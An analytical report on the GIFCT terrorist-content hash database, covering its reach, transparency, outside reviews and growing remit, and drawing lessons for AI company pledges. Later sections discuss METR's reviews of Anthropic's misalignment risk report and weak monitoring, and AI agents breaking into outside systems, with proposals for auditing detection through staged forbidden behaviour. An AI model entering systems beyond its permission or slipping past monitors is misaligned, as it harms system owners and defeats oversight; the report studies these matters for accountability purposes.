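There is some evidence that sharing helps companies with few resources. VOX-Pol's *What can we learn from the online response* reports that several smaller platforms detected the Halle video with the help of joint initiatives involving larger ones. Some of Ofcom's interviewees also believed that the database and the alarm had significantly reduced the spread of terrorist material on members' platforms. That seems reasonable for close copies on those platforms in the hours after an alarm. There is much less evidence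 that fewer people now see an attacker's video across the internet as a whole. The number of people who watched the Buffalo video on one small site was higher than the number of copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook counted.

### Where copies survive

Small sites outside the coalition are the most obvious gap. The Times of Israel's *Yom Kippur shooting video stays online despite crackdown* found that the full video of the Halle attack was still available on BitChute and 4chan roughly a day later. Some of these sites lack moderators, and the operators of others don't want to remove such material. The tools and training GIFCT offers could help a company like Streamable, but they are of little use on a site whose users are trying to preserve the footage.

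A surviving copy can cause harm much later. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video of the Christchurch massacre, but the Buffalo gunman still found it through 4chan, which he began browsing in 2020, at least nine months after the massacre. He wrote that the video led him to the killer's manifesto and that he then started to think about an attack of his own.

Edited copies also get past members' defences. Four days after Halle, someone uploaded a neo-Nazi propaganda video containing a clip of the gunman's footage to YouTube, a founding member of GIFCT, where it stayed up for about 16 hours. Counter Extremism Project's *Clip from Halle Shooter's Video Included in Neo-Nazi Propaganda Video on YouTube* asks how this could have happened if GIFCT's members had hashed the whole video. The likely answer is that video hashes often miss re-cut footage, so the clip could stay up even though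 the alarm was working as designed.

The coalition largely can't stop footage from spreading through private messages, because many services don't scan them automatically. Ofcom's interviewees thought that people had probably shared the Buffalo footage in closed groups, but couldn't prove it. New Zealand officials told Ofcom that strangers had sent videos of both the Christchurch and Buffalo attacks directly to Christchurch survivors, with hateful messages.

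GIFCT also sets no deadline for dealing with a match, as New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* noted in 2022. Members can therefore respond slowly without affecting their standing.

These checks on what remained online all date from 2019 to 2022. No comparable independent count appears to exist for any attack between 2024 and 2026, a period in which GIFCT has issued alerts more often than ever. The closest evidence is Howell's report in March 2024 that a video first broadcast on Twitch was still freely available online. It showed a protester setting himself on fire outside the Israeli embassy in Washington, and he later died. Because the video showed a suicide rather than an attack on other people, many platforms would have had grounds to leave it up with a warning, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat footage of a massacre.

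The AI pledges lack even this kind of evidence. Anyone can search for an attacker's video and see whether it is still online, which is how journalists and campaigners caught the failures described above. The AI commitments that outsiders can most easily check concern what a company has set up, such as a published safety framework or an outside auditor, and a company could do all of this without becoming any safer. For the break-ins of summer 2026, the equivalent of a view count would be the number of outside systems that a company's agents entered each quarter, along with how long the company took to notice each entry and tell the system's owner. None of the three pledges commits its signatories to publish these figures.

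## Whether outsiders can check what the coalition does

Journalists can search for attack videos that GIFCT's members have missed, but wrongful removals are much harder to find. If a company deletes a lawful post because it matched a hash, the author may never learn why, and outsiders can't inspect the database. They therefore have to rely on what GIFCT and the companies disclose to judge whether lawful posts are being removed.

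That information can come from GIFCT, which has published yearly reports since 2019 and commissioned two reviews that deal with the database. It can also come from companies that are legally required to answer a regulator, and at least one regulator has demanded answers from GIFCT members. An independent audit could provide it too, but no independent auditor appears to have examined the hashes.

### What GIFCT reports about itself

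GIFCT publishes a yearly transparency report because it asks its members to do the same, and it notes that few other non-profits do so (GIFCT, 2022). Most public knowledge of the database comes from these reports, which include some unflattering facts. In July 2021, five of the 14 companies with access to the database had never joined GIFCT or shown that they met its membership criteria, which include a public commitment to human rights. They had kept their access from the years when the founding companies ran the database themselves. GIFCT took over management of the database from Meta in 2022 and told non-member companies to start applying for membership or lose access, and all five lost access.

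GIFCT publishes much less about what happens after a match. Its reports don't show how many posts members removed because of the database, how many users appealed, or how many appeals succeeded. Only the members could supply these figures, because they run the platforms, and GIFCT doesn't require them to. Its membership criteria require regular transparency reports, but GIFCT explains that these need only include "numbers of takedowns in general". A company could apparently comply without disclosing how much terrorist content it removed, let alone how much of that the database helped it find.

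Many large services do not report even the first of these numbers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, studied the 50 most popular online services in a series called *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online*. It found that five of them published reports specifically about such content in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. The increase is encouraging, but the reports are not necessarily informative.

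GIFCT's own advisers have asked for more transparency. In June 2021, a working group led by Microsoft and the OECD made recommendations about the forum's transparency (GIFCT, 2021). Two years later, another working group concluded that transparency reporting could contribute substantially more to the fight against terrorist content than it did (GIFCT, 2023).

The rights groups feared that governments would use the database to get lawful posts removed, including by pressing individual companies. GIFCT reported in 2022 that it had received no formal government request for data about hashed content, or for access to it, over the previous year. But governments can press companies without going through GIFCT, and GIFCT does not report how many hashes began that way.

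### How many of the hashes are wrong

The feedback that members leave on one another's hashes is one clue to whether the hashed items meet GIFCT's criteria. In 2022, 34,014 hashes (1.63% of the total) had feedback. Members indicated that the items behind about 2,000 of these (6%) did not meet the criteria. No one disputed any of the hashes of attack footage that had feedback.

GIFCT also expressed the disputed hashes as 0.097% of the whole database. The evidence doesn't support such a low figure, because the calculation treats every hash without feedback as correct. Among the hashes that another company had commented on, about one in 17 was disputed. That isn't a reliable error rate either, because companies may be more likely to comment when something looks wrong, and GIFCT says that disagreements often reflect differences between members' policies. GIFCT rightly warned against applying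 its feedback figures to the rest of the database.

By the end of 2025, the share with feedback had risen only slightly, to about 2%. GIFCT also became less precise about the results, writing in its 2024 and 2025 reports that the "vast majority" of feedback indicated agreement without giving the percentage in dispute.

GIFCT tried a more direct check in 2022. It cannot see the content behind members' hashes, so it asked several members to take random samples of hashes they had added and compare them with the original files. Each company sampled three groups: propaganda from organisations on the UN sanctions list, footage of attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. The companies reported no significant quality problems. They found a "very small number" of wrong labels and an even smaller number of hashes that did not meet the criteria, which they corrected or removed.

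This was a sensible exercise, but it gives outsiders little to go on. GIFCT did not name the companies or publish the sample sizes or the number of errors. The sample size matters because a company that checks 300 randomly chosen hashes and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the hashes it sampled from are wrong. If it checks only 30, it can be that confident only that fewer than about 10% are wrong. In a database of 2.4 million hashes, even 1% would be 24,000. The companies were also judging their own earlier decisions, and for a small percentage of the hashes they no longer had the file.

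Errors were slightly more common among hashes with feedback from another member than among those without it. GIFCT took this as support for the feedback tool and the design of the exercise. But the result is more troubling than GIFCT suggests, because if the difference was only slight, hashes without feedback were wrong almost as often, and they make up about 98% of the database. Without the actual rates, outsiders cannot tell whether this means a handful of mistakes or thousands.

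The clearest error emerged separately, when a member noticed that two hashes matched a music video that was "not violent, graphic, or explicit". The member told the company that had added them, which looked again, agreed and removed them. GIFCT does not name the song or say how many posts the hashes had matched. Paresh Dave reported in WIRED (September 2024) that the hashes of a pop song, apparently the same one, had matched thousands of innocent posts.

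The feedback tool worked only because someone at another company looked at what the hashes were matching. A platform that deleted matches automatically would have removed the posts without noticing the mistake. GIFCT doesn't explain how a harmless music video got into the database, or how long its hashes had been there.

After these checks, the database had shrunk from about 2.3 million hashes to 2.1 million, a drop that a "very small number" of errors can't easily explain. GIFCT attributes the fall to the removals it describes, which included hashes that members withdrew as a precaution because they no longer had the original content. Such cases may account for most of the loss. If so, members had been sharing a large number of hashes that they could no longer check, though most of the removed hashes were not confirmed errors.

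### The BSR assessment

The most thorough review of GIFCT is a human rights assessment by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. GIFCT commissioned it in December 2020, after rights groups had asked for an independent assessment, and published it in full in July 2021. GIFCT paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. Besides GIFCT's members, BSR consulted around 40 individuals and organisations.

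Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, concluded that GIFCT is "one step removed" from most harm to users, because member companies decide what to take down. They thought the database's main danger was that companies using it would remove too much. They also thought a narrow shared definition of terrorist content could protect speech, since small companies could cite it when a government demanded broader removals.

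BSR's assessment looked mainly at what GIFCT should do in future. It did not audit the database, and the actions of individual members were outside its scope. People who read the drafts asked BSR to examine the two times GIFCT had activated its crisis protocol by then. Allison-Hope and colleagues agreed that someone should, but they lacked the time and remit. The assessment could therefore identify ways the system might harm people, but not how often it had done so.

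It made 47 recommendations, to be carried out over three to five years. The table tracks the recommendations that would most help outsiders check GIFCT's work, based on GIFCT's reports up to the end of 2025.

| What BSR recommended in 2021 | What GIFCT has reported since | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews all content before a company adds its hash, ideally with two reviewers and senior approval | Companies must state that an item meets the criteria; GIFCT describes experts reviewing content but mentions no such rule | Unclear |
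| Every company that uses the database lets users appeal | Membership requires a way to act on appeals, and non-members lost access in 2022 | Yes |
| The database blocks hashes that several members dispute until someone reviews them | No such block | No sign of it |
| Outsiders review the hashes every year and publish the results | No such review | No |
| Approved researchers get access to hashes and the related content | Access remains limited to GIFCT and its members | No |
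| Members disclose matches, removals, appeals and response times | Members need only publish general removal figures | No |
| GIFCT discloses cooperation on attacks that don't trigger the crisis protocol | Yearly counts of the attacks that members discussed | Mostly |
| GIFCT considers giving non-companies a share in board decisions | Two more companies have elected seats for 2026 | Partly |
| GIFCT publishes summaries of board and advisory committee minutes | The board, staff and committee share minutes with one another | No |
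| The advisory committee publishes a yearly statement on GIFCT's performance | The committee's chair writes a letter in the annual report | In form |

GIFCT has mostly adopted the changes it could make by itself, such as writing a human rights policy and counting the attacks that members discuss. It has made little progress where members would have to disclose more or outsiders would have to see the hashes. Legal limits partly explain this. The law restricts how long companies can keep removed content, and BSR acknowledged that a full outside review might have to wait for exemptions. But no such law prevents a company from counting its successful appeals, or GIFCT from publishing a summary of a board meeting.

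Human review is harder to assess because members may already follow the rule in practice. GIFCT wrote in 2022 that members' specialists label content after reviewing it. Either the music video got past a specialist, or it came from a company that doesn't do this review, in which case BSR's recommendation would have addressed the cause.

The change to the board is modest. Allison-Hope and colleagues thought a board of four founding companies was "not a sustainable model" beyond the first few years, and they wanted GIFCT to consider within two years whether people from outside the industry should share in its decisions. In 2024 GIFCT changed its rules to allow up to two elected members, citing BSR's assessment as one reason. Smaller companies now have a say, but only companies can vote or be elected.

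The advisory committee's yearly letter hasn't become much of a check either. In the letter published by GIFCT (2025), the departing chair, Ghayda Hassan, described GIFCT's governing bodies as "mature, constructive" and looked forward to further growth. Her praise may have been deserved, but a letter of thanks is a poor substitute for an evaluation. GIFCT has also paid the committee's chair since 2022, and it gets its money from the companies on its board.

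Tracking progress on BSR's recommendations has become difficult. GIFCT introduced the progress table in its 2022 report as covering all 47, but the table leaves out 24. It lists two as complete and 21 as under way. GIFCT may have completed some of the missing ones in 2021, but the omissions include human review of hashes, the yearly outside review, researcher access and disclosure by members.

BSR is also no longer well placed to criticise GIFCT. It advised GIFCT on carrying out the recommendations in 2022, and said in that year's report that it was "impressed" by GIFCT's efforts. It later helped GIFCT conduct human rights reviews of 11 companies in 2024 and five in 2025. Lindsey Andersen, who co-wrote the assessment, praises the partnership in GIFCT's report for 2025. This is not improper, and BSR's help probably improved some companies' policies, but it means that the organisation best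 able to judge whether GIFCT had followed the assessment was working for GIFCT.

### The START review

GIFCT's second major review was of the database itself. In 2024 GIFCT asked START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, to lead a working group of member company representatives and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the group was to meet about five times between April and October, look for gaps in the criteria for adding hashes, and suggest how to expand the criteria.

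The group considered how companies used the database and how effective it was, questions BSR had largely left aside. Its plan did not include comparing hashes with the files behind them, as an audit would. A few meetings with members could establish what companies found useful or confusing, but not how many hashes were wrong.

The group looked into why so few members gave feedback, and GIFCT said it was working to remove the obstacles in line with the findings. In February 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that it would carry out START's recommendations that year, but the share of hashes with feedback did not noticeably change in 2025. GIFCT's account of how it was refining the database in 2025 doesn't mention START or go through its recommendations. In it, GIFCT says another group will meet in 2026 to consider improvements.

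GIFCT has published START's report, so outsiders can at least compare the advice with later practice. It has been less open with some other work. In August 2026 it released a summary of a project with the British Home Office on how terrorists use file-sharing services, but the full report is available only to members (Mellea and G., 2026, *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report*).

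### Why there has been no independent audit

An auditor can't judge a hash without the original file. GIFCT doesn't have that file, and the company that added the hash eventually deletes it. BSR collected three proposals for addressing this problem. Each company that contributes hashes could keep the matching content in an archive open to reviewers. GIFCT could keep a central archive for all of them. Or reviewers could compare the hashes with an existing collection of terrorist material, such as the one held by Tech Against Terrorism.

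Allison-Hope and colleagues considered the last of these the most feasible in the short term because it would work with the existing database. But it would mainly confirm hashes that were already correct. If a hash matched nothing in the collection, the auditor couldn't tell whether it came from a harmless music video or from genuine propaganda that Tech Against Terrorism had never found. The two archives would let the auditor check, but a central one would also gather a great deal of violent and private material in one place. Critics called it a "honeypot" that would attract thieves, and they also expected legal trouble.

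An auditor could avoid much of this danger by checking new hashes. Each month, the auditor could pick 25 hashes at random from those each company had just added, and the company could show the auditor the matching files before its retention period ran out. After a year, the auditor would have checked 300 hashes per company and could publish a usable error rate, without anyone needing a permanent archive. Older hashes would remain unchecked, and companies would have to be legally able to show removed content to an outsider, but this would be a large improvement on having no error rate.

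Secrecy does protect some legitimate interests. BSR examined them in connection with Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about child abuse through an industry body called the Tech Coalition. It warned that publishing details could help offenders evade detection, discourage companies from taking part by exposing them to lawsuits, and prompt governments to demand information about users. BSR's solution was to disclose more to a selected group than to the public. This is reasonable as long as the group includes someone who is free to object. At GIFCT, the group with fuller access consists almost entirely of the companies that contribute the hashes.

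Participants in an October 2025 discussion were still asking for many of the safeguards BSR had proposed in 2021. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), they wanted systems that outsiders could audit, a way for users to challenge wrongful removals, and reports explaining how operators handled errors and government requests. They credited GIFCT for its human rights work and advisory committee. One participant argued that refusing to share hashes would probably do more harm to human rights than sharing them, particularly where children were at risk.

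The discussion also covered how companies have begun to share usernames, web addresses and other signals besides hashes, which would make an audit harder. Someone whose username is shared by mistake could lose their accounts on several platforms, whereas a mistaken hash affects copies of one file.

### Answers that the law requires

A regulator can ask questions that GIFCT doesn't ask its members. In March 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices requiring Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit to explain what they were doing about terrorist and violent extremist material on their services. The Commissioner published findings a year later.

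Google's answers included facts that no GIFCT report contains. Over nearly a year, Google received 258 complaints from users around the world about suspected terrorist material made with Gemini, its AI model. It used hash-matching to detect child abuse images made with Gemini, but not to detect terrorist material. GIFCT's reports list Google as a user of the database but don't specify which Google products are covered.

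Telegram, which is not a GIFCT member, answered about five months late, and the Commissioner fined it nearly A$1 million. The main advantage of a legal notice over a voluntary survey is the possibility of a fine, since a company can skip awkward survey questions without penalty.

Legal notices have limits too. The Commissioner relied on the companies' own descriptions of their systems and did not check the hashes in the database. The complaints about Gemini don't establish how much terrorist material people had made with it. A regulator can use a notice to learn whether a company uses a safeguard and how many complaints it has received, but finding out whether the safeguard works requires testing it.

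### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic has let outsiders examine more than GIFCT has. It publishes reports on the dangers of its own models, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's claims using non-public information.

On 20 October 2026, METR published the first of two important reviews, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

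Because models are improving quickly, it matters why the risk is low. It may stay low as capabilities grow if good safeguards are the reason, but if the reason is the model's limited ability, the reassurance no longer holds once the next model is more capable. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

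METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions had therefore made the report more reassuring. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, but the public learned about their combined effect only because METR was able to describe it.

The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on 5 November. METR used internal data to estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks. It found that they were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

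Here Anthropic's redactions went further, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is plausible, since other developers could follow a description of what makes research faster. But the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's estimate, so they have to trust METR's judgement, much as readers of GIFCT's 2022 report have to trust the companies that sampled their own hashes.

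The important difference is that an outsider, METR, assessed Anthropic's work and published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike. No outsider has been able to write anything comparable about GIFCT's database. METR could not establish that Anthropic's models were safe, but it could judge how strong the evidence was, and it found the evidence weak.

### What an auditor under the 2026 accord would need

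The six companies that signed the 2026 accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The accord doesn't set the terms of the audits, so each contract will set its own. GIFCT's experience suggests some terms worth insisting on.

GIFCT's members could not check some of their hashes because they had deleted the original files. An AI company could create the same problem by discarding the logs of what its agents did. An auditor examining a break-in months later needs the agents' commands, the monitoring system's alerts and the staff's response to them, so the company would have to agree in advance how long to keep these records.

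The auditor should also choose what to examine. Random samples work well for estimating what proportion of hashes are wrong, but badly for finding rare, serious events. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds no break-in, the true rate could still be close to 1%, or up to 10,000 break-ins in a million sessions. The auditor would have to search all the logs for warning signs and interview the people who handle alerts. It would also help to stage some forbidden behaviour and count how often the company's monitoring caught it. This would address METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the monitoring missed most of the staged cases, the fact that it found no real ones would be little reassurance.

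BSR wrote a critical assessment of GIFCT while GIFCT was paying it, so auditors can criticise a client honestly. The problem for BSR's independence came later, when it took on further work for GIFCT. An AI auditor that hopes to sell the company advice or win next year's contract has a similar reason to soften its criticism. American law bars accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. The signatories could voluntarily adopt the same rule, and could have the independent board committee, rather than the managers under review, hire and dismiss the auditor.

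The auditor should be able to publish its conclusions in its own words, including any disagreement with the company. Some evidence will have to stay secret, because a full account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat it. The auditor could then do what METR did in October and state whether the withheld material makes the company look better or worse. A government agency or a second auditor could read the complete version, which would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing finding by calling it dangerous.

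The auditor's right to publish should also cover how companies respond to its recommendations. GIFCT kept its own record of progress on BSR's recommendations, and that record did not include the ones that would have opened the database to outsiders. If the auditor keeps the list, a company can still reject a recommendation, but the list will include the refusal and the company's reasons.

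## Whether the remit keeps growing

In 2017 companies could share a hash through GIFCT's database only if the picture or video came from a group under United Nations sanctions. They can now also share hashes of attackers' own footage, of manifestos, and of magazines from groups the UN has never listed. GIFCT also plans to help them exchange information other than hashes. Critics call this expansion mission creep, but some of it addresses critics' own complaint that the original rule was biased.

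| When | What GIFCT added | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Images and videos from UN-listed groups | Companies needed a standard they could all accept |
| March 2019 | Footage by attackers or their accomplices | The Christchurch livestream |
| July 2021 (announced) | Manifestos, branded publications and web links | The UN list left out most far-right material, and the database could not take PDFs |
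| December 2022 (published) | Written tests for material from unlisted groups | The 2021 review of the rules |
| September 2025 | Alerts about attackers who were active online but made no footage | New kinds of attack did not fit a procedure designed for livestreams |
| 2026 (planned) | Signals other than hashes | Extremists operate across several platforms |

### From a list to a set of tests

The founding companies chose the UN list to find common ground, as GIFCT (2021) explains in a review of the database's rules. In practice, the list confined the database almost entirely to Al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups.

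GIFCT's first exception, for the Christchurch video, covered only footage. Members could not share a hash of the PDF of the gunman's manifesto. A few months later, the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, cited that manifesto as a direct inspiration. The Christchurch gunman had cited Anders Breivik, who released a 1,518-page document before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011. None of the three men's writings qualified for the database, because none of the men belonged to a listed group and manifestos usually circulate as PDFs.

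By July 2021, 93% of the hashed material came from UN-listed groups. Many people BSR consulted for its human rights assessment thought this reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism, which concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacists. GIFCT interviewed all its members about what they could handle and commissioned papers from outside researchers. Two academics who drew on those papers, Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, recommended rules that applied to every ideology and considered what the content was as well as who produced it. Researchers at Hedayah, a counter-extremism centre in Abu Dhabi, warned that labelling content as terrorist could silence political opposition. GIFCT decided to add manifestos, branded publications and links that Tech Against Terrorism had flagged.

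The detailed rules appeared in GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). Apart from footage of attacks, material from a group that the UN has not listed must pass four tests:

- its producer is not a government body;
- it carries a logo, slogan or other mark of a violent extremist group or movement;
- hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex is central to that group's ideology;
- the material itself calls for violence.

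An item must also be a manifesto, a branded publication or a flagged link. If a neo-Nazi group published a magazine under its own emblem, an issue that urged readers to attack mosques would qualify, but one that only praised the group's founder would not. GIFCT worked with outside experts to choose manifestos and publications, but the rules do not name them.

### Correcting a bias or loosening a definition

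A coalition can widen its remit by applying its existing standard to people the old rule overlooked, or by lowering the standard for everyone. One test is whether the new material would have qualified if Islamic State had made it. The Christchurch video would have, so including it corrected a bias. The same goes for the magazine that urges attacks on mosques, except that its file format would not have qualified.

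The tests for unlisted groups are stricter than the original rule. Anything a listed group produces is eligible, while an unlisted group's publication must itself call for violence. An Islamic State video about street repairs in Mosul could therefore qualify, but a similar video from an unlisted neo-Nazi group could not. Members might never hash the street repairs video, but the rules still cover more of the Islamic State's material, which is the imbalance critics complained about.

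Glorification, a vague category, was already prominent in the database before the scope grew. In July 2021, when the label applied only to content from UN-listed groups, it accounted for 77% of all the hashed material. By the end of 2025 its share of all hashes was about 70%, and it now accounts for about three-quarters of behavioural labels. GIFCT may have counted distinct items in one year and hashes in the other, but there is no sign of a rise. Douek's objection to sharing such judgements therefore applies to the database under its narrowest rules as well.

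GIFCT's wider rules are less biased, but it is much harder to tell whether the database's contents are too, because GIFCT has not published figures that would show a change. Its reports for 2023 and 2025 do not give the share of the contents that comes from UN-listed groups. Members can label a hash by ideology, such as white supremacy, Islamist extremism or Hindutva (an extreme form of Hindu nationalism), but GIFCT reported that only 7% of hashes had such a label at the end of 2023. Its report for 2025 gives no breakdown by ideology. Footage from the far-right attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo makes up about 7% of the hashes, and the first two attacks already made up 6.6% of the hashed material in July 2021, before the Buffalo attack. The database held about 200 distinct texts at the end of 2025, the same as two years earlier, although members may also have hashed images taken from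 manifestos.

Some proposals would loosen the definition. In GIFCT's report for 2023, Ghayda Hassan, then chair of the Independent Advisory Committee, urged the forum to look beyond official terrorist designations and find solutions for "borderline content such as violent extremism, dehumanization, and misinformation". GIFCT published a report on borderline content that year but did not add misinformation to the database's criteria. Adding it would be a much larger change than admitting neo-Nazi magazines, because misinformation need not involve violence.

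Members already find it difficult to agree on who counts as an extremist. Few of them disputed hashes in 2023, but when they argued that an item did not meet the criteria, the issue was usually whether a terrorist or violent extremist entity had produced it. The UN list avoided that argument for the groups it named, and each expansion beyond it gives companies more such decisions to make.

The next difficult case is nihilistic violent extremism, in which people encourage or commit violence without a clear political cause or organisation. Their material often has no group logo or central ideology of hate, so GIFCT would have to drop or weaken two of its four tests to admit it, unless the material was an attacker's own footage. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists an article from September 2026 on how to define the phenomenon. The concern is serious because some of these online subcultures exploit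 children. But a definition broad enough to include them could also include a lot of dark humour and violent fiction.

The 2025 incident response framework is a milder expansion. Fink, GIFCT's executive director, said in the launch statement that it would address "a broader range of harms". According to GIFCT, seven of the 28 activations between January and 10 November 2026 were Digital Footprint Incidents, the type used when attackers made no footage. These alerts can't spread a mistaken hash, but they encourage members to look at what a person posted before an attack, which may include lawful material and conversations with people who had no part in it.

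GIFCT's wider programme has grown too. It set up a working group on terrorist financing for 2026, and that October it held an event with Meta in Mexico City on the links between terrorism and crime. Discussing a new topic doesn't remove any posts and shouldn't automatically count as a new power, but the categories GIFCT added in 2021 also came out of a year of discussion.

### From files to people

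In 2025 a group of investigators from member companies concluded that hashes were no longer enough, because extremists move between platforms. GIFCT responded with an Information Sharing Non-Disclosure Agreement to help members exchange other kinds of signal, and expected them to adopt it in 2026. Another group was to study the sharing of web addresses and how users move between services.

This is potentially a larger change than any earlier one, because a username can identify a person. Signals can also be ambiguous. White supremacists use the number 1488 as a code, but it can also be part of a date or an address. A company can compare two pictures when it receives a hash, but with a username it may have to trust the sender's judgement about someone it knows nothing about.

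Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion warned of "scope creep", in which signals collected for one purpose are gradually put to less justified uses. They thought Muslims, LGBTQ people and speakers of minority languages were more likely to suffer from mistakes, and that small platforms had the least capacity to catch them. Some financial companies have begun exploring ways to contribute signals about fraud and child exploitation. The Central Bank of Ireland already has "trusted flagger" status under EU law, so platforms must prioritise its reports of suspected fraud. Both examples suggest that a system for sharing signals will attract organisations with their own purposes, though neither involves GIFCT.

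The Global Network Initiative suggests safeguards such as storing less data, preventing bulk downloads, detecting unusual activity automatically and requiring a person to review high-risk signals. GIFCT has promised "appropriate guardrails" and consultation with human rights experts, but its 2025 report doesn't specify the guardrails. The non-disclosure agreement may protect users' data and continuing investigations. It could also make it harder for members to tell outsiders what they are sharing, which would make GIFCT's work even harder to check.

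### The Israel–Hamas war

Hamas and its allies attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and filmed some of the killings. GIFCT activated its response at the Incident level, which did not allow members to add hashes of the footage to the shared database.

The war also exposed a problem with both routes for admitting a group's propaganda. The United States and the European Union designate Hamas as a terrorist organisation, but it is not on the UN sanctions list. To use the tests for unlisted groups, a company would have to decide whether Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007, was a government body. The answer might differ between a video from its armed wing and a statement from the health ministry. Companies could reasonably disagree, and one company's answer can easily affect another's users through a shared database.

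GIFCT worried that too much of the material was staying online. In August 2024, Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content on Elon Musk's X* reported its concern about Hamas's posts on X, which belonged to one of GIFCT's founding members. Companies could also make the opposite mistake and remove news, commentary or evidence from Gaza along with the propaganda. The exclusion of governments is also contentious. Under the four tests, footage released by the Israeli army can't qualify, whatever it shows, while footage from Hamas might. GIFCT can answer that it was founded to deal with non-state groups, but people who think both sides have committed atrocities are unlikely to see the rule as neutral.

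Hassan wrote that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had exposed weaknesses in companies' policies, and that layoffs had greatly reduced their capacity to moderate. She drew a different lesson, that GIFCT should rely less on official designations. But disagreement over Hamas is also a reason to let each company decide how to classify groups. If governments can't agree on a group this prominent, a small forum run by companies has little authority to decide for its members.

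### Lost evidence of war crimes

Fighters often film their own crimes, so a video can be both propaganda and evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on execution videos from social media. The Syrian Archive, which preserves war footage, and WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, have long warned that automatic removal can destroy such videos before investigators save them.

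Sharing hashes can make the loss of evidence more complete, because several platforms may block a video that a witness has nowhere safer to keep. According to the Global Network Initiative's account of its discussion, removed content may also be impossible to recover. An archive for investigators would have to receive the files before companies' retention periods ended.

GIFCT's growing remit is probably not the main cause of this problem. Suppose the Al-Nusra Front, a UN-listed group that fought in Syria, filmed a hospital after a government air strike and put its logo on the video. Under the original rule, the video's origin would have made it eligible for the database if a company had removed it as terrorist content. The later tests are safer in one respect, because they exclude material that an army publishes about its own operations, but they could still cover a manifesto or magazine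 containing images that an investigator needs.

GIFCT's reports do not show how much evidence its database has helped to destroy, and companies also delete a great deal using their own software. The case against automatic removal in general is therefore much stronger than the case against GIFCT.

### The argument against narrowing the remit

Jonathan Russell, who succeeded Hassan in 2025, writes in GIFCT's report for that year that returning to a narrower remit would be "an abrogation of responsibility", though he acknowledges the temptation. He argues that the threat has changed, because extremist subcultures now reach younger people and their activities overlap with child sexual abuse, suicide and sextortion (blackmail using sexual images). A forum that recognised only groups on a government list would miss much of this.

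Russell also observes that there is less international agreement than before on how to define the problem, and less room for civil society to operate. Both observations weaken his case. GIFCT says the thresholds for its database rest on "broad consensus" among its members. If the remit grows while international agreement shrinks, GIFCT will have to settle more disputed cases, and fewer independent groups will be able to object.

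The safeguards GIFCT cites include a code of conduct for using the database, members' own review of matches, and members' human rights commitments. These measures mostly govern how companies use an existing category, and they don't make anyone responsible for refusing a new one. GIFCT again received no formal government requests for hash data in 2023, but its 2025 report does not cover the subject.

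The advisory committee could do that job, but its last two chairs have argued for expansion. One of its two vice-chairs is now the Australian government, which won't reassure the rights groups that feared government influence. GIFCT could instead give each new category a two-year expiry date. It would then publish how often members had used the category and how often they disputed its hashes, and drop the category unless the results justified keeping it.

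### The same pressures in AI

GIFCT's remit now extends to AI. Five of its members offered AI services by the end of 2025, and a working group that year mapped how extremists use AI to recruit people and move them towards violence. The extension applies an existing definition to a new technology, since a propaganda picture poses much the same problem whether a person drew it or AI generated it.

AI developers face a harder problem when they share information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum exists to share safety information, but its members are also competitors. Their safety and commercial interests overlap when someone copies a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The developer has a safety reason to warn the others, because the copy may have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and a commercial reason, because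 the copier gets cheaply what the developer spent heavily to build. The warning might list the same suspicious accounts and patterns of use in either case, so outsiders would struggle to tell which interest it served.

GIFCT's history suggests that outsiders should ask for a list of what Forum members may share, with the date and reason for every change. It is not evidence that the Forum has moved from safety towards commercial concerns, or that governments have sought other uses for the Forum's information. Adding break-ins by AI agents to a list that began with biological weapons would resemble adding the Christchurch video to GIFCT's database, because both apply a standard of severe public harm to a case that nobody had planned for. If the list came to include copying that threatens only a developer's revenue, a standard based on harm to the members would replace the one based on public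 harm.

The White House commitments of 2023, unlike GIFCT's database, included sharing information with governments, so government access needs separate limits. Officials who received a list of accounts flagged for questions about weapons might later want to use it for immigration checks or trade disputes. Companies could reduce that risk by agreeing with the government beforehand on what officials may do with the information and when they must delete it.

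## Whether companies stay and keep promises when it costs them

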